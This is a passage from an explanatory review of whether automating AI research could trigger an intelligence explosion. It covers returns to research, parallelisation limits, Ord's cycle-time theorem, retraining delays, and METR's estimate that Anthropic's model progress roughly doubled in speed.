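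Greater AI capability without more chips fails to keep progress accelerating for a different reason. Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers and enough chips to run the equivalent of 1,000 more. Even if AI learned to do nearly every task, the total effort would never exceed that of 2,000 researchers, because spreading the same chips across more tasks doesn't create more labour. Since each improvement is harder to find than the last, a fixed amount of labour produces slower and slower progress.

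Tadepalli expresses both requirements as returns. The efficiency return is the ordinary return to research, applied to the AI labour that the same chips supply. The capability return is the number of times the limit set by human tasks doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Both have to exceed 1:

| Return | Main estimate | 95% interval | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
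| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Both | | | 49% |

The capability estimate starts from METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software. To estimate the share of research that AI can automate at a given horizon, Tadepalli uses the distribution of working hours across tasks of different lengths, and concludes that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human work.

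That 60% comes from only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, and none took longer than 18.5 hours. Using every task longer than one hour would lower the figure to about 30% and the capability return to about 1.4, which is still above the threshold but leaves much less room for error. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, while much of the work left to people may have neither.

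The efficiency estimate gives a return barely above 1, because Tadepalli puts efficiency growth at about 2.5-fold a year and the growth of research staff at about 2.4-fold. The efficiency figure combines four estimates that disagree widely. The lowest, about 9% a year, counts only the improvements that Gundlach and colleagues found to be independent of scale. Leaving it out would raise the return to about 1.26, while using it alone would lower the return to about 0.1.

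Tadepalli varied the six inputs at random in 200,000 simulations, and both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of them. That share depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose to cover the published estimates, so it isn't the probability of an explosion. Efficiency alone prevented an explosion in 37% of the simulations, and capability alone in 7%. Knowing the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, and knowing the growth of research inputs would remove another 11%. None of the other four inputs accounts for more than 2% by itself. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

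Companies might find ways round the tasks that AI can't do. Forethought notes that firms can usually substitute one input for another more easily over long periods than short ones. Jones has suggested that this is because they gradually invent methods suited to whichever inputs are plentiful. A laboratory with millions of AI workers could reorganise its research in the same way, perhaps within days or weeks if those workers thought quickly enough. It might find a way to develop AI that needs less human judgement or fewer large experiments.

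AI might also take over all the tasks, which Tadepalli's model assumes cannot happen. Full automation would remove the capability requirement but not the efficiency requirement, which was not met in 44% of the simulations. The model probably also understates the effect of superhuman research judgement, because it treats an AI that chooses research directions better than any person as merely more efficient at that task. But it leaves out the need for computing to run experiments, which could stop an explosion even when both returns are above 1.

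### How many researchers can work at once

In Jones's equation, the exponent λ accounts for duplicated work but doesn't limit the speed of progress. With λ at 0.6, a workforce 100,000 times as large makes progress 1,000 times as fast, and an even larger workforce would be faster still.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. They would have to identify possible changes, build them and test them, probably several times over. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, but someone would first have to develop it.

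Trammell calls such tools parallelization technology. They let people or machines divide up research, coordinate it and put the results together. At any time, useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer: the researchers or the technology for using them together. Suppose that ideas become twice as hard to find while the number of AI researchers grows fourfold, and that progress is proportional to the number who can work usefully. Trammell's three cases then look like this:

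| Growth in the number research can absorb | Percentage rate of progress | What follows if the pattern continues |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold or more | Doubles | The explosion that standard models predict |
| Threefold | Rises by half | A slower explosion |
| Twofold | Stays the same | Exponential growth, perhaps faster than before automation |

A return to research above 1 is therefore still necessary for an explosion with fixed inputs, but it is no longer sufficient. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter constraint. If so, we can learn little from historical data about the other constraint, which might become important only when the number of researchers grows extremely fast.

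He gives two reasons to expect a limit in AI research. Many computations in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones, so extra chips can run more experiments at once but can't make any of them finish sooner. Researchers also have to avoid repeating one another's work, learn from one another's results and agree on what to try next. They can't avoid this by trying everything at once, because even if each of a model's ten trillion parameters had only two possible values, there would be 2 to the power of ten trillion possible models.

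Trammell expects a large but limited one-time increase in the number of researchers who can work together, because AI systems can share knowledge so easily. But copies tend to think alike, which reduces the benefit of adding more of them. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr. Developers may eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones, and smarter individual systems would speed up research even if their number didn't grow.

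Tests of AI teams so far show useful but shrinking gains. *Agensh (2026)* gave teams of different sizes six hours to reproduce an existing program. One agent's version passed 34% of the tests, 128 agents reached 51%, and 1,024 agents reached 55%. The gains may have shrunk partly because the remaining tests were harder. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting (2026)*, running four agents in parallel helped on three of four tasks but not on the fourth, which involved improving the training of a small language model.

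Much larger teams can still be worth using. According to *Avalon-M1 (2026)*, about ten thousand AI agents worked at once in the group that produced OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Human researchers chose which version of the problem each group worked on and passed ideas between groups. OpenAI didn't try the problem with a single agent, so nobody knows how much using so many agents helped.

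Better organisation can also raise the limit. *AReaL-RSI (2026)* compared ways of organising agents trying to make programs run faster on AI chips. Agents that shared their results and had specialised roles produced programs that ran in 1.9–27.5% less time than those from agents working independently. These are modest gains from one change in organisation, and Trammell's argument depends on how quickly such gains accumulate as AI improves.

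To find out, Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as making NanoGPT, a small language model, train more efficiently. Giving each group the same amount of time would let researchers separate the effect of crowding from the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. They would look for the point at which extra agents mostly duplicate work, then test how far better coordination tools shift that point. The *Agensh* test resembles the first half of this experiment, but its agents were copying an existing program, which is probably easier to divide up than a search for new ideas.

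## The time each round of improvement takes

A new AI system can't help design its successor until someone has trained and tested it, however many agents a company runs. Most growth equations leave out this wait and treat improvement as continuous, with each gain immediately speeding up further research. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord includes the wait and finds that it largely determines whether growth can have a finite-time singularity. The cycle time is the length of one round of feedback, from when a system starts work to when its successor does. Ord calls it generation time, a term also used for the interval between parents and children or between successive neutrons in a chain reaction.

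### Growth in rounds

Suppose a technology X has a growth exponent of 2, so that its rate of change is X². If X starts at 1 and time runs in years, X becomes infinite after one year. Now suppose improvement comes in yearly rounds, each of which adds X² as calculated from the level when the round began. After one year X has only doubled:

| Year | X | Doubling time over the past year |
|---|---|---|
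| 0 | 1 | |
| 1 | 2 | 12 months |
| 2 | 6 | 7.6 months |
| 3 | 42 | 4.3 months |
| 4 | 1,806 | 2.2 months |
| 5 | about 3.3 million | 1.1 months |
| 6 | about 11 trillion | 0.6 months |

This is much faster than exponential growth, but X is finite on every date because six years contain only six rounds and each adds a finite amount. A steeper rule would not change that. If each round added e^X, X would grow as a tower of exponentials, one level taller each year, but never reach infinity.

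The table also shows why cycle time and doubling time are different things. Doubling time depends both on how long a round takes and on how much it adds:

doubling time = cycle time / number of doublings in the round.

Here the doubling time falls from 12 months to about 17 days while the cycle time stays at a year. The sixth round contains nearly 22 doublings, but they all arrive together at the end, so none of them helps to produce the others. A forecaster who tracked only doubling times could easily and wrongly infer a singularity.

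### Ord's theorem

Let Tₙ be the time the nth round takes and ΔAₙ the amount it adds to capability A. Ord proves that A has a finite-time singularity if and only if both of these hold:

- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + ... has a finite total.
- ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + ... grows without limit.

Infinitely many rounds must fit into a finite time, and their gains must raise capability without limit. Ord calls the time requirement the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes concern infinitely many steps.

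If the cycle times have no finite total, only finitely many rounds finish before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so capability is finite on that date. If the gains have a finite total, capability never rises above its starting level plus that total. If the cycle times have a finite total and the gains do not, capability passes every level after some finite number of rounds, and all the rounds finish by the date T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + ..., so capability goes to infinity by then.

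Even huge gains per round don't produce a singularity if the rounds shorten too slowly. In one of Ord's examples, the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. A starts at 1 and rises to 2, 8 and 2,048 over the first three rounds. After the fourth, a little over two years in, it has 620 digits. But A never reaches a singularity, because the total time the rounds take, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... years, grows without limit.

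In a contrasting example, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. Four rounds again take a little over two years, but A rises only from 1 to about 3. Infinitely many rounds would take about 100.6 years in total, so A becomes infinite at that point. After half that time, A has reached only about 70, and by then each round would have to take far less than a trillionth of a second.

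### Halving the cycle time, with and without a floor

The simplest case that meets both conditions is the speed explosion that Chalmers described, which Ord traces to Solomonoff. Speed doubles each round, so the rounds take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on, and speed goes to infinity at 4 years.

Infinitely many rounds could fit into a finite time even if the machines didn't double in speed every round. Moravec found that it would be enough for the nth generation to be n² times as fast as the first. The rounds would then take 2 years, 6 months, 2.7 months and so on, a total of about 3.3 years. If the nth generation were only n times as fast, the rounds would take 2 years, 1 year, 8 months and so on. About 12,000 rounds would fit into the first twenty years, but the total time would grow without limit.

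Now suppose no round can take less than a month. The first five take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, which is 46.5 months altogether, and speed has risen 32-fold. The sixth would have taken about three weeks but takes a month instead, as does every round after it. Speed then doubles monthly, which is extremely fast but exponential, and nothing special happens at 48 months. Other floors give very different results:

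| Shortest possible round | When rounds stop getting shorter | Gain by then | Yearly growth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | just before 48 months | 1,024 times | about 10^110 times |
| 1 month | 46.5 months | 32 times | 4,096 times |
| 3 months | 45 months | 16 times | 16 times |
| 6 months | 42 months | 8 times | 4 times |

All four floors rule out a singularity, but their practical consequences differ greatly. Growth of four times a year is roughly the rate at which Eth and Davidson estimated that AI software was already becoming more efficient in 2025. So the length of the shortest round matters much more than the fact that one exists.

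### What keeps rounds from getting shorter

Ord thinks it very unlikely that the time each round takes can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some parts of AI take much longer to improve than others. Replacing the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades, and improving a model's main training takes months. An AI could take only seconds to redesign its scaffolding, the software that lets it use tools and organise its work. But scaffolding is a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so he expects these quick gains to run out soon unless the slower parts improve too.

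In the software loop, the stock of chips is fixed, so chip production doesn't set the pace. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that training seems to be the most important delay. The largest runs can take three months or more. Developers might avoid some of this delay by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training, but Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how far that could go.

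Experiments also take time, and some of their steps have to wait for others. Rounds might even get longer if more capable systems take longer to test and companies insist on testing them. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a roadmap for research on self-improving AI, lists the rising cost of validating new systems as a possible limit on long-term growth.

Eth and Davidson reply that developers can partly choose how long a training run lasts. If progress were very fast, a model would soon be out of date, so developers would have a strong reason to finish it sooner. For example, if algorithms made training 30 times as efficient, a company could cut a two-month run to 20 days and still have a tenfold gain left for a more capable model. They conclude that retraining would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent one, because runs could approach zero length if each were somewhat shorter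 than the last.

That last step requires more than runs getting somewhat shorter. If runs take 60, 45, 37.5 and 33.75 days and the pattern continues, each is shorter than the one before, but none takes less than 30 days. Even runs that approach zero can do so too slowly for a singularity, as in the examples above. The argument gives a good reason to expect runs shorter than today's, but not any particular minimum length.

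### How much retraining slows the software loop

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, estimates the delay from retraining. Its median assumption is that, without retraining, software must double about five times before progress becomes twice as fast, which corresponds to a growth exponent of 1.2. With retraining, progress becomes twice as fast only if training also takes half as long. A company can halve the training time by using one doubling of training efficiency to train an equally capable model with half the computing power, instead of a better model with the same amount.

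With retraining, software must double six times instead of five before progress becomes twice as fast, and the exponent falls to about 1.17. Progress still accelerates, but the acceleration takes about 20% longer. The effect is larger in more extreme scenarios. If one doubling of software would have doubled the pace without retraining, it takes two with retraining.

Forethought also built spreadsheet models that begin when AI has just automated AI research and software is doubling roughly every month. In the version with retraining, half the computing goes to research and half to continually training the AI. The models give these times until capability becomes infinite:

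| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First training run of 30 days | First training run of 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

In the spreadsheets, retraining makes the explosion take two to three and a half times as long, compared with 20% longer in the simpler calculation. The results differ because the simpler calculation assumes that companies gradually shorten their training runs as progress speeds up, while the spreadsheets assume that runs still take 30 or 100 days when full automation arrives. Retraining would therefore slow the next stage more if automation came as a surprise than if companies had seen it coming.

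Neither calculation includes a minimum cycle time. The simpler one lets training time halve repeatedly, and the spreadsheets let training improve the AI continuously, so they can still reach infinity. Forethought acknowledges that the delay could be much longer if developers can't spread training over enough chips to shorten it. But the spreadsheets also leave out improvements that need no retraining, such as running the same model more efficiently, and these could make an explosion faster.

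### Faster than exponential without a singularity

Any fixed delay, however short, also removes the singularity from Jones's equation. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* makes research effort in the equation depend on the AI systems that existed a fixed time earlier, because new ones take time to deploy. In the paper's worked example, where the return to research is about 1.39, capability becomes infinite after about 17 months if there is no delay.

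Even with a delay of three months, growth is very fast. The logarithm of capability eventually doubles about every 6.4 months, so a thousandfold gain becomes a millionfold gain 6.4 months later and a trillionfold gain 6.4 months after that. With a delay of one day, the logarithm would double about every two days. The proof applies only if all the feedback passes through the delay, so it doesn't cover a system in which some improvements help immediately.

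With a minimum cycle time, the pace of growth therefore depends on how much each round improves the AI. In the halving example, growth became exponential because every round doubled speed. If each round instead added a fixed amount, growth would become linear, and if better AI made each round's percentage gain larger, growth would stay faster than exponential. The size of these gains depends on returns to research, which can't be derived from the theorem.

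Ord finds it quite plausible that each round yields a fixed percentage gain. If so, he expects progress to begin at the exponential pace set by human researchers, then accelerate as AI shortens the rounds. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth would settle into a much faster exponential, and it would finally level off as it reached limits on algorithms, chips, training data or intelligence itself. In this account the acceleration is temporary, like the growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues describe.

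Cycle time also limits what a company can achieve by spending more. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) studies a small improvement that would lead to R times as much improvement one development cycle later. If R is above 1, the effect grows from cycle to cycle. More researchers and chips can speed up this growth, but the effect can never grow by more than a factor of R per cycle. If R is 2 and a cycle takes six months, the effect can at most double every six months, whatever the budget.

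None of this makes a slow takeoff likely. Ord points out that AI could be dangerous even if it only made progress ten times as fast, without changing the shape of the curve, because each year would then bring a decade of progress. A takeoff with monthly rounds could easily be what Bostrom calls moderate, lasting months or a few years. A long minimum time per round does make a takeoff lasting hours or days less likely, because the whole change would have to happen within one round or through improvements that need no retraining.

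Ord told Robert Wiblin in an interview recorded in July 2026 that he thinks self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion. The theorem gives this view only limited support, because it rules out infinite growth but allows growth by any finite factor within a year. Knowing the length of the cycles at leading companies would help, and Ord suggests requiring the companies to report it.

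### How the measure of intelligence affects the curve

The shape of the curve also depends on how researchers measure capability. Doubly exponential growth in A, for example, is only exponential growth in log A. Similarly, in the halving example, a floor on the time per round makes growth exponential only if capability is measured as speed, since the logarithm of speed would grow linearly.

Ord's test for a singularity depends less on the choice of scale for intelligence. Cycle times are measured in months whichever scale is used, and if A grows past every level, so does log A.

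The test can still give different results for measures that don't rise together. An AI that completed METR's kind of tasks with perfect reliability at any length would have an infinite time horizon on METR's measure. It might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples, and another AI might solve much harder problems with less computation.

Algorithmic efficiency has a similar weakness. Much recent progress has come from training on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Ord notes that even unlimited computing might not produce an AI that does well on tasks without such checks. Efficiency could in principle go to infinity while the system remained worse than people at some kinds of work.

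Chan and colleagues find it unclear how a single measure of software quality should weigh efficiency against capability. Anyone who plots both on one curve has to decide how many extra AI researchers a gain in capability is worth, and that decision can change whether the curve bends upward.

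## How much AI now speeds up AI research

Cunningham and colleagues measure efficiency and capability on a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score. In their model, acceleration becomes self-sustaining when each extra point increases the amount of research a company gets done by about 15%. Their rough estimate for the period up to mid-2026 is 9% per point. Both figures are very uncertain. They wrote before METR published the results of an eleven-week study inside Anthropic, which found that progress there had roughly doubled in speed.

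### The condition for acceleration

In this model, better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and research effort produces better algorithms. Each link has an elasticity, and acceleration sustains itself if their product exceeds 1:

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate the return to research by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They take both to be growing threefold a year, which gives a return of 1.

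To estimate how capability responds to efficiency, they assume that doubling efficiency helps a model as much as doubling its training compute. In Epoch's data, index scores rise roughly in a straight line with the natural logarithm of training compute, with a slope of about 6.5. Doubling efficiency therefore adds about 4.5 points (6.5 × ln 2).

They have almost no direct evidence on how much each index point adds to research effort, so they calculate how much it would have to add for one doubling of efficiency to lead to another. They get 1/6.5, or about 15% per point. Doubling efficiency raises the index by 4.5 points, which at that rate doubles research effort. With a return of 1, the extra effort doubles efficiency again. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching models made its research 15% more productive.

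The estimate of the actual effect starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In the system card, a report Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, staff said AI had made them about four times as productive. Spreading a fourfold gain over 16 points gives ln 4 / 16, or about 9% per point. The product of the three elasticities is then 0.56, so a doubling of efficiency leads to only about half of another doubling.

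Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Labour is only one input to research. If it makes up a third of the total and the elasticity of substitution is 1, quadrupling labour raises research effort by a factor of only 1.6, or about 3% per point. The calculation also combines a survey about one model with the index score of another.

Other errors could make the loop look too weak. Estimates of algorithmic progress range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, and a faster rate implies a higher return to research. If research effort still grows threefold a year, the productivity gain needed over 16 points varies enormously:

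| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Gain needed over 16 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.37 | about 790 times |
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 19 times |
| 3 times | 1 | 12 times |
| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 9 times |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 3.2 times |

The two lowest figures are estimates by Gundlach and colleagues for small and frontier training runs. The tenfold figure covers all the methods developers use to improve a model, not only its main training. If that figure is right, a true fourfold gain in research effort would be enough for acceleration.

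The 9% is also an average over 16 points, and the latest points may have added more than the early ones. Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect is growing, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and again over the last four, the average would still be 9%, but each of the last four points would have added about 17%, above the threshold. Checking this would require measuring how much each successive model adds to research.

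### Trials and surveys of productivity

Researchers use "uplift" for the factor by which AI multiplies what a person gets done. In an early trial, with data from February to June 2025, METR found that experienced open-source developers took 20% longer to complete tasks when they used AI tools.

METR began a larger trial with newer tools that August, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, judged its data unreliable. More developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. If those developers benefit most from AI, leaving them out makes the measured uplift too low. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who signed up, and it couldn't reliably measure how long developers spent on a task when they ran several AI agents at once.

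Surveys avoid these problems but depend on people's own judgement. Technical workers in METR's survey, published in May 2026, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. According to the forum user wunan, an earlier Anthropic system card had given a median of 2 and a mean above 3 for heavy users. Wunan doubted these figures because the 2025 trial suggested that people overestimate how much AI helps them. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic staff were informally reporting gains of about 12 times by November.

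METR (2026) criticised the staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative response. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. Reported uplift has clearly risen over time, but the size of the rise is much less certain because the surveys asked different people different questions.

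### Code, decisions and computing

Companies can count code more easily than research. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic report that the code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. This doesn't imply an eightfold rise in research, because coding is only part of the work. For example, if coding makes up a third of the research input and the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work is 1, an eightfold increase in code alone doubles research output.

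Kwa (2026) tried several standard economic models, and all of them implied an uplift of more than 2x from coding agents alone. This result assumes that code is as concise, and each line as useful, as before 2025. That is a strong assumption, because AI can easily write long code that achieves little. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

Favaro and Clark also compared decisions about AI research made by Claude models with those of human researchers. Mythos Preview's choices were better 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. This comes closer to measuring research ability, but good individual decisions don't necessarily make a project successful. Cunningham and colleagues report that on longer work, recent models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but solve few complex debugging problems.

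In July 2026, OpenAI said that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less. The increase suggests that OpenAI finds AI coding valuable, but it doesn't show how much research OpenAI gets in return. The increase also complicates the calibration. If total research effort now grows fourfold a year while algorithmic efficiency still triples, the return to research falls from 1 to 0.79, and the threshold rises from 15% to about 19% per point.

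### METR's study of Anthropic

Another approach is to measure how fast the models themselves improve. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) did this with internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined benchmark results, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

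METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3. The main evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

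Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations. The index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would exaggerate the speedup. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do, which would make comparisons with their models misleading.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speedup, though it thought other factors had probably contributed to the faster progress of late 2025. Outsiders can't properly check this guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove information that could help other AI developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but it noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

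The findings bear on a commitment in Anthropic's safety policy. According to Cotra, who works at METR but not on this study, the policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration is met when AI has plausibly doubled the rate of progress, compared with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. In August, Anthropic said in the public version of a report that AI had sped up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration, but the study's uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 is too wide to show whether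 the factor is above or below two.

### What a doubling implies about researchers

Cotra argues that researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Progress comes partly from better algorithms and partly from more training compute. If each contributes half and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. If algorithms contribute two thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. To allow for uncertainty about how much of the speedup AI caused, she uses a range of 2 to 3.

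Researchers also need computing power to run experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally and the elasticity of substitution is 1, the speed of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour. Making progress two to three times as fast would then take four to nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so Cotra guesses that the uplift now has to be about tenfold.

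This is close to the staff's informal figure of 12, but the agreement is weak evidence. If labour made up a third of the input instead of half, the required factor would be 8 to 27, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find.

The rise in reported uplift from 4 to 12 also doesn't show that each index point now helps more. Anthropic's scores have recently been rising by about 29 points a year, a trend dprkay (2026) used in *dprkay's Shortform* to reanalyse METR's graph. At that pace, they would have risen about 17 points between April and early November. A threefold increase in uplift over 17 points is between 6% and 7% per point, slightly less than the earlier 9%. The surveys are too rough for this to be strong evidence against a rising effect, but they don't support one either.

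### Feedback or more spending

A company can also improve its models faster by spending more on compute. With algorithmic efficiency tripling and training compute quadrupling each year, the index should rise by 6.5 × ln 12, or about 16 points, a year. If compute grew tenfold a year instead, the index would rise by 22 points, more than a third faster, without any extra help from AI.

Spending on training compute is unlikely to explain a full doubling, because compute would have to grow nearly 50-fold a year. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR examined Anthropic's compute data and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. But this doesn't rule out other spending, such as larger budgets for experiments or training data.

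A forum commenter, matheus popst, argues that companies may be getting temporary gains by scaling up expensive new methods from a very low starting point. The Epoch index had already sped up in 2024, which the commenter puts at least 18 months before AI coding tools helped researchers much. Since progress could accelerate then without much help from AI, the recent speedup might have a similar cause. METR's attribution to AI concerns the present and rests on evidence that the commenter could not have seen, but the earlier speedup is a good reason not to assume that AI is behind every acceleration in AI progress.

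Some of the gain may also be a one-time jump. In dprkay's reanalysis, Anthropic's scores fit well with a jump at the arrival of its largest models, the Mythos family, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. If a larger model caused the jump, the lasting speedup is closer to 1.6 than 1.9. A few models released over one year are too little data to reliably distinguish a jump from a change in slope.

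Better AI can lead to more spending by raising revenue. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, revenue at leading AI companies excluding Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026. Companies can spend this revenue on chips, but an acceleration that needs ever more chips isn't self-sustaining.

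METR's time horizons provide a separate measure of progress. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long each task takes people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons themselves were less reliable. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a plausible systematic error could more than double or halve them.

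A reliable average doubling time shows that progress has been fast, but progress is accelerating only if the doubling time is getting shorter. The people who timed the harder tasks may have been more skilled, which could bias the doubling time itself, and ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure. An acceleration could therefore become harder to detect as it becomes more important.

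### Naam's argument that the loop is too weak

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the futurist Ramez Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, but argues that this feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone produce runaway improvement. He expects AI to progress very rapidly compared with other technologies, but doesn't expect a sudden explosion. In his view, each further gain takes exponentially more resources, and companies may need better AI just to keep up their present pace.

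Naam uses Cunningham and colleagues' model, but their own calibration implies that the loop needs to be only about 1.8 times stronger. Different assumptions about labour could explain much of the gap. If labour is a third of the research input, a fourfold uplift over 16 points gives a loop strength of 0.19, which would have to increase about fivefold. A twofold uplift gives 0.09, which would have to increase nearly elevenfold.

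METR's later results allow a rough check. As in Fermi's pile, a loop of strength k below 1 multiplies progress from outside inputs by 1/(1 − k) once growth has settled down. A loop as weak as Naam proposes would therefore make progress only 11–25% faster. If AI caused all of the measured speedup, METR's figures imply:

| Estimate of the speedup | Strength of the loop (k) | Increase needed to reach 1 |
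|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest alternative analysis) | 0.09 | 11 times |
| 1.4 (all developers' models) | 0.29 | 3.5 times |
| 1.9 (main estimate) | 0.47 | 2.1 times |
| 2.9 (highest alternative analysis) | 0.66 | 1.5 times |

Naam's estimate fits only the low end of METR's range. METR's main estimate is much closer to the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, in which progress eventually becomes about 2.3 times as fast. Progress could therefore be twice as fast even if the loop is well below the threshold.

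But the table can't rule out a stronger loop. The formula assumes that the speedup has stopped growing, but with k above the threshold of 1, it would keep growing. Such a loop might have doubled the pace of progress so far and be about to double it again. The 1.9 estimate compares the average pace in two periods, so it doesn't show whether progress is still speeding up within the second period.

Naam published in September, and his claim that there were no signs of acceleration now looks wrong for Anthropic. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) takes METR's findings as evidence for the opposite view. Until recently he thought superintelligence was most of a decade away, but he now expects it by 2030. He expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months.

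A reader objected that someone who used AI every day in an ordinary job saw no such speedup. Patel agrees in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that current models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive at work. AI can still speed up AI research if it is much better at research with clear, checkable goals than at most jobs. Cunningham and colleagues consider this kind of narrow acceleration more likely in the near term.

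Cotra goes further in her reply. She thinks a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if faster progress produces better AI researchers, which then speed progress up again. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over that period. However, shortages of computing and human judgement would probably matter more as AI labour became more abundant, so their absence at today's level of uplift is weak evidence about later stages. Smith (2026) questions in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* whether safety debates should centre on such an event. Smith had written in an introduction to Naam's essay that AI would look godlike by 2040 either way.

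### Forecasts of acceleration

In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, the experts on the 2025 panel gave a threefold speedup by 2029 a 20% chance, and the superforecasters gave it 8%. Those forecasts now look low if progress at Anthropic had already doubled in speed by October 2026. However, the threefold speedup has not happened, and the panel was not forecasting one company's benchmark scores. METR estimated that progress across all developers had sped up by a factor of only 1.4.

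People inside the industry have generally expected faster change. In May 2026 Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human help. In a September white paper, Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI's chief scientist, among others, described a scenario in which a year of advances takes only weeks, according to *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026). A year of progress in five weeks would require a roughly tenfold speedup, five times what METR measured. Hinton and his coauthors considered an intelligence explosion far from certain, because limited computing, diminishing returns or long training runs could prevent it.

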